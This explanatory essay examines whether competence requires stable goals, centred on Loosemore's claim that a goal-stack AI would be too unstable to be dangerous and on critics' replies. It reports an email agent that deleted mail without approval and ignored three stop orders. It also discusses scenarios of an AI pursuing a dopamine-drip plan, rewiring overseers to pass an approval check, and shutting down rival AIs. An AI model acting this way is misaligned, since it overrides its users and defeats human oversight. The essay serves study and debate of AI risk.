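# Does capability require stable goals, or can unstable goals coexist with competence?

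## What are goals, motivational stability and competence?

Motivational stability is the degree to which the goals of a system, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, and its interpretation of those goals stay the same over time and across situations. It comes up in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because many of the best-known warnings describe a machine that pursues one goal with enormous skill and never abandons it. Some critics, including the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, reply that such a machine would be too unstable to become that skilled. In *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (2011), Loosemore regarded the traditional ways of controlling an AI as inherently unstable.

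Whether the critics are right depends partly on the facts and partly on what the terms mean. A chatbot that forgets an instruction and a woman who changes career at forty both have unstable goals in some sense, but there is no reason to expect both kinds of instability to imply the same thing about competence.

### Goals, final goals and subgoals

A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour, or the machinery inside it, steers towards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the example of running the Boston marathon. Someone with that goal trains, eats sensibly and turns up at the start on the right day. A mere desire to run it may never affect what the person does, and a habit of morning runs may carry on long after it has stopped serving any purpose. Psychologists tell a goal from a habit by changing the situation. For example, an experimenter moves the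 water in a maze after a rat has learned where it is. If the rat stops going to the old spot after very little retraining, that counts as evidence that it was seeking the water and not just following a learned route.

A stable goal often produces changing behaviour, so a change in a system's behaviour from one day to the next is weak evidence that its goal has changed.

Goals are also hard for an observer to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe two ways of looking for them. The behavioural way credits a mouse with the goal of reaching the cheese if that hypothesis predicts the mouse's moves well. The mechanistic way looks inside the system for a state that corresponds to the goal. Both have trouble determining which goal the mouse has. It may want this cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict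 the same path through the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that conclusion is too strong, the ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether a goal is stable. If the mouse walks away from cream cheese, an observer can say that its goal changed, or that its goal was always more specific than it had seemed. A claim that a goal has changed therefore needs a description of the goal detailed enough to settle such cases.

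A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it serves another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More computers would help, so acquiring them becomes a subgoal. If the AI found a much better algorithm, it might drop that subgoal, but its final goal would stay the same. Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns, so changing subgoals doesn't indicate a problem.

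The same paper names two theses that arguments about AI risk rely on. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals favour the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Neither thesis implies that final goals remain stable. *Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary on Bostrom's later book, describes Bostrom as supposing only that a superintelligent AI *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals, and it emphasises the "could".

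### A goal stack on an errand

One simple way to organise goals is a goal stack, a last-in, first-out list of explicit goals. The system works on the goal at the top. If that goal is too big to achieve directly, the system adds ("pushes") subgoals above it. When it has met a subgoal, it removes ("pops") it and returns to the goal beneath. Psychologists and computer scientists have used goal stacks for decades, as Altmann and Trafton (2002) recount in *Memory for goals*.

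| What happens | The stack afterwards, top goal first |
|---|---|
| She decides to post the parcel | post the parcel |
| The box is open and the post office is a mile away, so she adds two subgoals | seal the box; get to the post office; post the parcel |
| She tapes the box and removes that subgoal | get to the post office; post the parcel |
| Her bicycle gets a flat tyre on the way, so she adds a subgoal | mend the tyre; get to the post office; post the parcel |
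| The tyre holds air again and she removes the subgoal | get to the post office; post the parcel |
| She arrives | post the parcel |
| The clerk takes the parcel | (empty) |

*Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist who gets a flat tyre on the way to a friend and has to stop and fix it. This changes the cyclist's immediate goal but not the destination. A stack of goals works well for this sort of surprise, because dealing with the obstacle can be added as a new goal on top of the others.

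A goal stack works less well when news makes the top goal pointless. Suppose a woman is patching a tyre so that she can take a parcel to the post office, and a neighbour who is driving there offers to take it. Mending the tyre no longer helps get the parcel there. But in the simplest kind of stack only the newest goal directs behaviour, so she finishes the patch, removes the subgoal, and only then looks at the goal underneath. Designers can avoid this problem. Altmann and Trafton mention at least one implementation in which the program can consult every goal on the stack at once. Their own objection is that the stack assumes perfect memory. She can return from "mend the tyre" to "get to the post office" only if the older goal is still there, and people do forget goals they have set aside.

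A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. In the example in *Utility function*, chocolate ice cream scores 8, vanilla 5 and no ice cream 0. Guaranteed vanilla has an expected utility of 5, an even chance of chocolate or nothing has 0.5 × 8 = 4, and a 70 per cent chance of chocolate has 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The agent therefore prefers the 70 per cent gamble to the vanilla, and the vanilla to the even chance. Doubling all the scores would change none of these choices, which is why Abel and Ho insist that a single utility number has no meaning by itself and that the function's content is the ordering of preferences behind it. Unlike a goal stack, a utility function has no items to complete and never empties.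 A design can contain both. The one that Loosemore (2014) criticizes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* has explicit goal statements, machinery for breaking them into subgoals, and an expected utility function over states of the world.

### Four ways for goals to be unstable

A system can drop a goal without that goal being unstable. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), a framework for judging whether an AI system keeps a constant identity, defines goal persistence as keeping objectives in force until they are completed, revised or expire. Revision is the difficult case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) contrasts a system that reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence, which is desirable, with one that works hard towards a misreading of what its users intended. The same paper finds no accepted criterion for telling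 the two apart. Even without such a criterion, it helps to separate four things that people call instability.

In unstable interpretation, the stated goal stays the same but the system interprets it differently on different occasions. An email assistant with a standing instruction to keep an inbox tidy might archive the newsletters on Monday, then delete everything more than a week old on Tuesday, even though the mail is much the same. The interpretation can change from one step to the next, because the system can read the goal differently each time it turns it into an action, and vaguer goals leave more room for this.

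Goal loss occurs when a system forgets, neglects or gets distracted from a goal it was pursuing. In a well-known case from February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment and safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that handles email and calendars, to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffold (the software around an AI model that stores notes, task lists and instructions and feeds them back to it) condensed the earlier conversation to make room. By Yue's account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, compaction removed her original instruction. The agent started deleting mail in bulk and continued through three orders to stop, until Yue ran to her computer. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking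 about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she later admitted to a "rookie mistake". The agent lost a condition on the task but remained fully able to delete email, though this is one anecdote and the diagnosis is Yue's own. Goal loss typically happens over the course of a task, because it takes time, or a lot of intervening text, for an instruction to be lost.

Inconsistent preferences are choices that conflict with one another across wordings, contexts or repeated trials. For example, a scheduling assistant might pick the budget review when asked which of two meetings to keep, and pick it again when asked which to cancel. No ranking that puts one meeting above the other fits both answers. The answers may be single steps made a second apart, and the same conflict may recur for years whenever anyone asks, so the inconsistency can itself be quite stable. People also make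 conflicting choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as a long-standing observation that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory.

A system's final goal changes when it comes to pursue something else for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child without much liking children, and who correctly predicts that they will come to value this child for its own sake. Bostrom distinguishes this from self-discovery, in which a person learns what they wanted all along, so only their belief about the goal changes. The two can look alike from outside. People's final goals usually take years to change, but a computer program's might change overnight if its makers retrained it.

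A person's final goals can remain stable even when they lose track of their immediate intentions. For example, someone can hold the same final goals from age twenty to eighty and still forget why they walked into the kitchen.

### Competence, by range and by length

Competence is reliable success at tasks, but the term means little unless we specify which tasks and how long they are. A common measure of length is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as 50 or 80 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that would take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

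Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AIs barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to thirty therefore adds much less difficulty than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

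The range of tasks an agent can do matters as much as their length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers abilities that bear on AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes exponential progress on some capabilities and weaker performance on tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can be very good at coding and mediocre at choosing what to work on, so a description of it as competent should specify the range of tasks.

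### Three versions of the claim

The claim that competence needs stable goals comes in versions that differ in how much competence is at stake.

On the any-competence version, a system needs stable goals to be good at anything at all. This is trivially true in one sense, since a hand reaching for a cup will miss if its owner's aim changes halfway, but the goal only has to stay stable until the reach ends. A program that translates each sentence afresh carries no goal from one sentence to the next and may translate very well. In a discussion under *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that general intelligence seems to require many-step plans and that planning seems to require goals. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully support the any-competence version, because a plan requires a goal only until the plan is finished, and the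 next plan can serve a different goal.

The long-task version limits the claim to work with many steps, and simple arithmetic shows its appeal. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goal at each step, the steps are independent, and a lost goal never comes back. The chance of still having the goal after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent after ten steps and less than 1 per cent after five hundred. This result depends mostly on the assumption that lost goals stay lost. If the system can periodically reread a written instruction, the calculation no longer applies, and the dispute shifts to whether the stability has to be inside the system or can come from its surroundings.

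Another version concerns open-ended self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly redesigns itself or builds its own successor. According to this version, final goals have to survive repeated changes to the machinery that holds them, for as long as the process runs. It is ambiguous whether stable goals are needed for the improvement to continue or only for the original goal to survive. Systems might keep becoming more capable even if the final goal changed at each step and the original goal was lost.

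The same system can support one of these claims and refute another. Suppose an agent did excellent ten-minute jobs while its goals changed from hour to hour, but failed at week-long projects because of those changes. It would refute the claim that any competence needs stable goals, support the claim that long tasks need them, and leave the claim about self-improvement open. A single competent system with unstable goals is enough to refute the claim that stable goals are necessary over the relevant range of tasks, but any number of such systems would be compatible with the weaker claim that instability makes competence harder to reach.

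The answer matters for AI risk. If competence requires stable goals, an AI system with unstable goals will be less dangerous because it will stay incompetent. If it doesn't, nothing prevents such a system from becoming powerful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes knowing which goals a system pursues as foundational for predicting and governing it, so people would need some other way to predict what a powerful system with unstable goals will do.

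## What is the argument that a goal-stack AI would be too unstable to be dangerous?

Richard Loosemore thinks that a machine whose goals had gone wrong in the way the best-known warnings describe couldn't become powerful. His favourite target is a scenario he calls the Maverick Nanny, in which programmers tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it decides that the best way is to put everyone on a dopamine drip. Writers still discuss scenarios of this kind. Walsh and Osborne (2026), in *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, consider how a badly thought-out prompt could lead an advanced AI to cause a disaster. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that an AI much smarter than people would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones.

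Loosemore made his case in pieces between 2005 and 2015, in mailing-list posts, an article and two versions of a paper. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. The feared AI runs on a goal stack.
2. A generally intelligent AI needs very broad goals, such as "improve thyself", and a goal stack has to interpret them before it can act.
3. Nothing in a goal stack settles the interpretation, so what the system will do is indeterminate.
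4. A system in that condition behaves erratically and never becomes generally intelligent.
5. Systems that do become generally intelligent stay steady because a very large number of weak constraints guide them together.
6. Engineers can choose those constraints so that the system is benevolent, and it will then remain so.

If all of this is true, an AI with a goal stack will be too confused to threaten anyone, and an AI capable enough to be a threat will be a kind that engineers can make safe.

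### Two ways to motivate a machine

Loosemore (August 2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, separates an AI's intelligence from an underlying motivational system that determines what the intelligence feels compelled to do. The default motive is curiosity, without which the machine "just lies in the crib and dribbles". Two months later, Loosemore proposed a motivational and emotional system "distinct from the immediate goal stack", in a message that Wilson (2005) quotes and criticizes in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*. So his own design included a goal stack for immediate tasks, and his complaint is about machines whose motives also come from the stack.

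Loosemore explained how the alternative would work in February 2011, on the mailing list Extropy-chat. He pictures thought as a swarm of simple agents, each adjusting to fit its neighbours. Outside signals, such as those from the eye, hold some agents in place, and the others settle around them into larger structures that represent the system's current situation. The motives are another, diffuse set of constraints, which push the system towards wanting certain things and towards getting them in ways that fit its other motives. Loosemore calls the process weak constraint relaxation. The constraints are weak because the system can violate any one of them, and it "relaxes" by settling into a state that satisfies most of them fairly well.

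With a goal stack, the woman with the parcel goes to the post office because "post the parcel" is on her list. With a motivational-emotional system, she goes because she is fond of the friend who will receive it, dislikes leaving jobs unfinished, and wouldn't mind getting out of the house, and together these reasons outweigh the rain. If she stopped wanting to get out of the house, she would probably still go.

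### Does anyone fear a goal stack?

Loosemore used this contrast to attack arguments about AI risk in a mailing-list exchange with Mark Waser, who had his own theory of how to make AI friendly. They were discussing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that almost any goal-driven AI would develop certain drives, such as drives to improve itself, be rational and preserve its goals. The exchange probably took place in 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, dates his talk on these drives to 3 March 2008 and links to a version of the paper from 30 November 2007. Loosemore also mentioned joining another list a couple of years earlier, and he was posting to that list in August 2005.

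According to Loosemore, Omohundro was assuming a goal stack without saying so. Only a machine with "improve thyself" at the top of an explicit list would pursue self-improvement as an absolute. For a machine with a motivational-emotional system, it could be only a tendency, as it is for people, who generally try to better themselves without being obsessed by it. Waser thought the hidden assumption was instead that the AI optimises, meaning that it looks for the most effective way to get what it wants, which it can do without a goal stack.

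The people Loosemore criticized support Waser on this. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) say they mean a goal architecture "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", which isn't a goal stack. Loosemore's 2014 paper broadened his target to include this design. He called the broader target Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge as symbols, each with a clear meaning, combines them into statements that have a degree of truth, and derives new statements by fixed rules. Its goals are statements of the same type, and it also has a utility function. It can use neural networks for side jobs such as vision, but not for the central reasoning.

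This makes the premise more accurate about the warnings of 2012 but not very relevant to present-day AI. Large language models are neural networks, and they don't keep their goals as logical statements, though the scaffolds around them often hold written task lists. Bensinger and colleagues predict goal-oriented *behaviour* without specifying the mechanism that produces it. Loosemore himself has said that the AI builders he talks to would never consider using a goal stack and a utility function in a real system. If he is right, a proof that goal stacks are unstable would have little bearing on the systems people build.

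### Does a vague goal make behaviour erratic?

Loosemore accepted that a goal stack works, more or less, when the goals are local and specific, like putting a red pyramid on a green block, so he wasn't claiming that every kind of competence requires steady motives. He doubted that a goal stack would scale up to vaguer goals. To give a machine the goal "improve thyself", a programmer has to write it in the language the machine uses to represent knowledge, and the phrase is so vague that the machine might add memory, rewrite its code to run faster or study ethics. Loosemore concluded that its behaviour would be completely indeterminate, and he expected a goal like "be rational" to cause random outbursts for the same reason. He said everyone assumed that a goal stack would scale up to goals like these, but nobody had tried it.

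Waser replied that the behaviour was indeterminate only because Loosemore had picked a goal with no criteria for success. Waser's longer version of the goal was, roughly, to become more capable of achieving any set of goals that someone might specify later. This helps because a machine could test itself on a wide range of sample goals and keep the changes that raise its success rate. Somebody would still have to choose the samples, so the goal would still be a little vague.

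Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, argues that a general AI should always hold several separately specified goals, some precise and fully achievable, others vague and only partly achievable. These goals restrict one another, so an odd reading of one wouldn't automatically control the machine's behaviour. The paper only proposes a design, so it can't show that such a machine would become generally intelligent. But it suggests that the problem Loosemore raises comes from giving a single vague goal absolute authority, which designers can avoid while still using explicit goals.

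The word "indeterminate" also blurs the difference between an unpredictable interpretation and an unstable one. A machine could settle on a reading that nobody foresaw and then stick to it for fifty years, which is roughly what happens in the Maverick Nanny scenario. A vague goal gives programmers reason to expect surprises, but it isn't enough to show that the machine's interpretation will keep changing.

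Programmers can also build the machine so that it has no phrase to interpret. If they write code that measures pleasure by dopamine levels and have the machine raise that number, this removes the instability, but the machine is still dangerous.

### Would a confused AI stay weak?

The oldest part of the argument is that confusion keeps a machine weak. In the August 2005 post, Loosemore considered an AI with violent motives that never becomes lucid enough to realise it could switch them off. He thought it was not headed for superintelligence and would "just thrash around" in the lab until someone shut it down. In a 2012 article, *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence*, he applied the idea to the dopamine drip. He argued that a machine that can't tell pleasing people from drugging them would be just as confused about everything else, including which end of a weapon to point at its target, and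 that a machine that confused throughout its development would never have become powerful.

Loosemore makes the same point in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer 2015 version of the 2014 paper. He asks why anyone would suppose that the AI ignored an inconvenient truth only this once. He thinks it more likely that the AI did so throughout its "childhood", in which case it's hard to see how it became superintelligent.

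Rob Bensinger replied to the 2012 article that Loosemore had left out the possibility that the machine understands exactly what people meant and doesn't care. An intelligent machine's accurate picture of the world can include what its makers wanted. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goals, which its makers wrote when the machine was still too simple to understand them. Adding an instruction to adopt better goals once it is clever enough doesn't solve this, because they have to write that instruction in code too and could get it wrong in the same ways. Bensinger also expected intelligence to be easier to instil than good values, because it's easy to use the real world to reward a machine for being smarter, but hard to find anything that rewards it for better answers to ethical dilemmas.

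People are in a similar position with evolution. They know sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they use contraception without feeling they have misunderstood anything.

If Bensinger is right, a horrible plan doesn't show that an AI is generally confused. An AI that plans to put people on a dopamine drip could have had an excellent record since early in its development, because it could choose that plan without getting any facts wrong.

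Loosemore answered that Bensinger had missed his point. He was examining other people's scenario, not making his own claim about how to program an AI's motives. In that scenario, the engineers have done their best and the AI sincerely pursues the goal they gave it. Suppose the AI describes that goal in words and the engineers agree with the description, but one day it announces that its goal code now requires an action that violates every part of the description. Any sensible design would include an instruction to stop and check in such a case, and because the check is part of the goal, the AI would have no motive to bypass it. An AI that ignored such a glaring inconsistency would presumably ignore others, and it wouldn't be very intelligent.

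One critic responded that the engineers in this story failed to give the AI the goal they described, and that its actions perfectly fit the slightly different goal it had been pursuing all along. Loosemore said that this was a different scenario from the one he had set out to attack. His complaint is fair against popular accounts in which the AI sincerely believes that a drip is what people meant by happiness. But an AI could be dangerous without believing this, so refuting those accounts leaves most of the danger in place.

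The remaining dispute is partly about engineering, and concerns whether a machine's goals draw on the same concepts as the rest of its thinking. If a machine uses one concept of happiness both to talk to people and to choose its plans, a gross error in the concept ought to show up in conversation. Someone has to separate the machine's goals from its knowledge to make it understand happiness everywhere except in its goals. A defender of Loosemore's position compared this to building a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button, which is possible but takes more work that nobody has a motive to do. Yet programmers routinely do something like it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A separate piece of code usually calculates the reward, and nothing the program learns about people's intentions changes that code.

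### Are many constraints different from one utility function?

Loosemore claims that large numbers of constraints keep a system steady, and a small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that a thousand equally weighted constraints all favour helping people, and a fault reverses ten of them. The total pull falls from 1,000 to 990 − 10 = 980, so the system still helps people. If the system's only motive is a single goal at the bottom of a stack, reversing that goal reverses its whole motivation. Loosemore compares the odds of a random fault producing violent motives to the odds of a cosmic ray giving somebody a working third arm. He says the system would always settle back towards a "large global attractor", a state it returns to from many different starting points.

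The calculation assumes that faults are independent. If a single cause, such as a skewed set of training examples, reversed 600 of the 1,000 constraints, the total would be 400 − 600 = −200, and the system would settle on the opposite of helping.

The constraints also have to agree with one another. Loosemore's model is vision, in which a thousand clues about a scene nearly all agree once the mind has worked out what it is looking at, because a real scene causes them. Human opinions about what an AI should do have no such common cause, and a critic guessed that fewer than 70 per cent of people would agree without reservation on any given position. Loosemore thought this critic had misunderstood how such systems settle. Even so, a network can settle firmly on an answer that most people would not accept.

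Waser's objection was that the two designs aren't really different. For any set of urges and constraints, he argued, there is a utility function equal to their weighted sum. In symbols:

U(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₙcₙ(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is how well situation x satisfies constraint i, and wᵢ is how much that constraint matters. Waser also thought that a system with several weighted goal stacks could imitate any motivational-emotional system, and he asked what Loosemore's design could do that the imitation couldn't.

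The existence of such a formula doesn't show how robust a machine is. Two machines could make the same choices in ordinary conditions, one by using a single stored formula and the other by letting a thousand small parts settle, yet damage to one part might ruin the first machine's choices while hardly affecting the other's. A network can also settle according to a formula that scores only its own internal states, in which case it doesn't necessarily have any goals about the world. But Waser's argument does weaken the claim that explicit goals *must* be unstable. If weighted goals can reproduce the effect of the constraints, they can also reproduce their stability, at least until part of the machine fails.

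Waser also worried that Loosemore's design, as specified so far, had no mechanism for making the whole system more efficient. He agreed that this made it safer, because such a mechanism could be a single point of failure, but he didn't see how the system could improve itself into something much more intelligent without one. With one, it would have to work out what utility function its urges added up to and then pursue it. So a motivational-emotional system might be either steady but limited, or ambitious and much like the machine Omohundro warned about. Loosemore regards people as systems of this kind and counts "approximately seven billion" working examples, though no person has yet redesigned their own brain.

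Nobody has tested the claim of extreme stability on a complete artificial system. In October 2005 Loosemore wanted to test it by building small cognitive systems with different motivational systems, letting them interact in simple virtual worlds and looking for signs of breakdown, for example when they faced threats. Wilson thought the idea was not unreasonable as research but "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic", because trial and error with an AI's motives would probably get everyone killed. By 2011 Loosemore was reporting on his website that his research indicated engineers could make human-like motivation extremely stable. In 2015 he acknowledged that nobody had yet built a general AI this way, which left human beings as his only working example.

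### Stable motives can be bad ones

Even if Loosemore is right about stability, it doesn't follow that the machine will be kind. In 2011 he claimed that if the system starts with intentions that are broadly empathic towards people, it can't come up with bizarre new ones that break a significant number of its constraints. The same mechanism would keep a system cruel if it started with cruel intentions.

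Loosemore also says that humans aren't safe, because evolution gave them selfish and aggressive motives alongside altruistic ones. His solution is to leave the selfish and aggressive modules out of the machine, which should produce an "altruistic saint". That only works if motives come in separable modules, and Wilson considered it an open question how far this is true of the human brain. The builders must also want a saint, since an army that preferred an aggressive machine could use the same engineering to build a stable one. Loosemore's reassurance therefore depends on engineers choosing to build a benevolent system, not just on their being able to.

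It's also unclear how much stability Loosemore wanted to claim. In 2011 he wrote that an AI of this type, given the chance to redesign itself, would keep its motives consistent with the original ones, so its empathy would not drift. Earlier, in the exchange with Waser, he had argued nearly the opposite against Omohundro's goal-preservation drive. He said that a system with human-like motives might rewire a drive to enjoy something it did not currently want, and that he could imagine doing this himself, perhaps as an experiment. And in August 2005 he thought an AI's final motives were "quite probably not determined by the motivations it starts with". These statements can be reconciled if only minor, harmless drives are open to revision, but then the system needs a reliable way to recognise which drives are minor.

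The 2005 post describes a different route to a benevolent machine. An AI motivated only by curiosity reads about its own design and realises that it could give itself any motive. Some motives, such as a passion for making paperclips, might lead it to destroy all sentient beings, while compassion for them would almost guarantee that it didn't. Loosemore thought the AI would be "slightly inclined" to choose compassion, though he didn't regard this as a law of nature. He also expected it to shut down all rival AIs until it could redesign their motives, so even the benevolent outcome gives one machine enormous power over everyone else.

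Brian Atkins, another member of the list, had objected that a machine with only a paperclip goal would have no reason to override it. Loosemore answered by describing how he had lost patience with his son, shouted, and afterwards wished he could switch his anger off for good. He said this wish came from self-knowledge alone, but it's hard to believe that affection for the boy played no part. The curious AI has the same problem, because a reason to avoid destroying sentient beings is already a value, and nobody has given the AI such a value.

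### The doctrine of logical infallibility

In a paper for a symposium at Stanford in March 2014, Loosemore makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on vague goals. It concerns a machine that reaches a conclusion by logic and then refuses to reconsider. Loosemore calls this refusal the doctrine of logical infallibility.

In Loosemore's example, the Maverick Nanny has concluded that it should put everyone on the drip, and its programmers protest that this is obviously an error. An AI that clever must know that its reasoning can fail. Some of its abstract terms have no sharp meaning, its probabilities contain errors, and new information can overturn what it believes. It also has to cut its searches short, and searching slightly longer might have led to a different conclusion. Yet it replies, in effect, that it doesn't care, because its conclusions are correct. Loosemore finds it incredible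 that a coherent intelligence could tolerate the contradiction between knowing it is fallible and acting as though it weren't.

Loosemore attributes the doctrine of logical infallibility to Muehlhauser and Helm, whose "Golem Genie" is an imaginary, immensely powerful being that follows its instructions literally. But a machine can follow instructions literally and still be uncertain about all of its beliefs. An expected-utility maximiser might give its plan only a 70 per cent chance of being the best one, act on it because every alternative looks worse, and change course when new evidence bears on its goal. If that goal is to raise a number that programmers have labelled "happiness", their horror at its plan to use a dopamine drip is evidence that they wanted something else, but not that the drip will fail to raise the number.

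A commenter under Loosemore's 2015 essay made much the same point by giving the coded goal a meaningless name, B001. The commenter argued that the machine may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but will keep maximising B001 because its programmers built it to. Loosemore replied that the comment only repeated the standard argument, which his essay had already refuted. But most of the errors he lists are errors of belief and calculation, which give the machine reasons to doubt that its plan will achieve its goal, not reasons to replace the goal.

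The contradiction arises only if the AI's goal refers to what its programmers intended. Then their protest is evidence that the plan fails by the AI's own standard, and ignoring it would be irrational. Loosemore recommends something like this, with code that checks the AI's plans against its programmers' stated intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had worried that an AI might satisfy such a check by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before checking whether *that* was all right. It would do so only if its designers had ranked efficiency above checking, and they could easily rank it lower. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example, but it makes safety depend on what the designers build in, rather than on a dangerous AI being self-defeating.

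### Could an unstable AI redesign itself?

Loosemore ends the 2014 paper optimistically. He expects an AI with this contradiction in its design to notice it and turn itself into a "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", his later name for a system that thinks and chooses using weak constraints.

This seems to conflict with the claim that instability prevents competence. The redesign would be advanced AI research, since the machine would have to understand its own architecture, predict how a completely different one would behave, and transfer itself without losing anything important. A logical AI that can do this has become competent despite the contradiction at its core, and one that can't will never carry out the redesign. Within two pages, Loosemore says both that the contradiction would make the machine break down on its first day and that the machine would diagnose the flaw and sensibly repair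 it.

In the 2015 version, Loosemore deals with this by treating the redesign as a fallback. He thinks the logical design is so inflexible that it will probably never produce an AI that can discuss its own flaws. In his "worst-case scenario", engineers get close to human-level AI with this design anyway and recruit the machine to help redesign itself. On this reading his two arguments are compatible, because one applies if the AI stays too weak to be dangerous and the other applies if it becomes clever enough to repair itself.

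The argument also needs the repair to make the AI safe. Loosemore says the AI would recommend the change because it predicts that it will otherwise become more unstable, not because of human values. A machine with that motive would fix whatever interfered with its goals. It could stop believing that it is always right and get much better at correcting its own mistakes while still aiming at the dopamine drip. Loosemore expects the new design to give the checking code final authority over every plan, but a machine would have a reason to arrange this only if it already cared what its designers intended.

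He also allows for a machine between the two cases. He notes that developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, and he describes a continuum from the most rigid logical design to a swarm whose work consists entirely of checks. An AI partway along this continuum could have enough checks to be competent at most things, including dangerous ones, but lack the check that would make it stop when people object.

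## Do coherence theorems require a capable agent to have consistent preferences?

Loosemore never proved that a confused machine must stay weak, but some of the people he criticized thought they could prove something similar. In a 2007 paper, Omohundro argued that an agent will waste resources unless it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, thinks Omohundro's paper is the source of many similar claims in AI safety. Both sides of the debate about AI risk can use such claims. Critics can say that an incoherent AI will stay weak, and people who fear AI can make the logically equivalent claim that a powerful AI will be coherent.

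### Paying to go in a circle

The best-known argument for consistency is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay more than a dollar for each swap to an option it prefers. The agent owns A, and a trader offers it three such swaps at a dollar each.

| The trader offers | Why the agent accepts | What the agent has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A | It prefers C to A | C, and $1 less |
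| B in exchange for C | It prefers B to C | B, and $2 less |
| A in exchange for B | It prefers A to B | A, and $3 less |

The agent now owns what it started with and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can begin again.

Such preferences can arise for ordinary reasons. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes someone choosing between cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. They can't taste a difference of one lump and want to limit their sugar, so they prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste a difference of two lumps and have a sweet tooth, so they prefer three lumps to one.

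The simple version of the pump fails if the agent knows which offers are coming. It can see that if it held B, it would then buy back A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with A and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave it with C and $1 poorer, which it prefers. So it makes the first swap, refuses the second and ends up with something it likes better than what it had.

Gustafsson gets around this by having the trader ask for money first. The trader tells an agent that owns A that it can pay a dollar now to be left alone. If it refuses, the trader will offer it B for A, free of charge, and if it refuses that too, the trader will offer it C for A. The agent works backwards from the last offer. It would accept C if offered it, so the offer of B would be a choice between B and C, and it would take B. If it doesn't pay now, then, it will end up with B, and it would rather pay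 a dollar to keep A. So it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson holds the agent's inconsistent preferences constant throughout, so the money pump is not directly an argument against goals that change.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the main theorem in this area. It concerns lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it uses four axioms about an agent's preferences:

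- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers the certain B when that chance is low enough.
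- Independence: if it prefers A to B, then it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, provided the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that represents them. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*, this means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

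Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

where L(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery L, and the sums run over all the outcomes.

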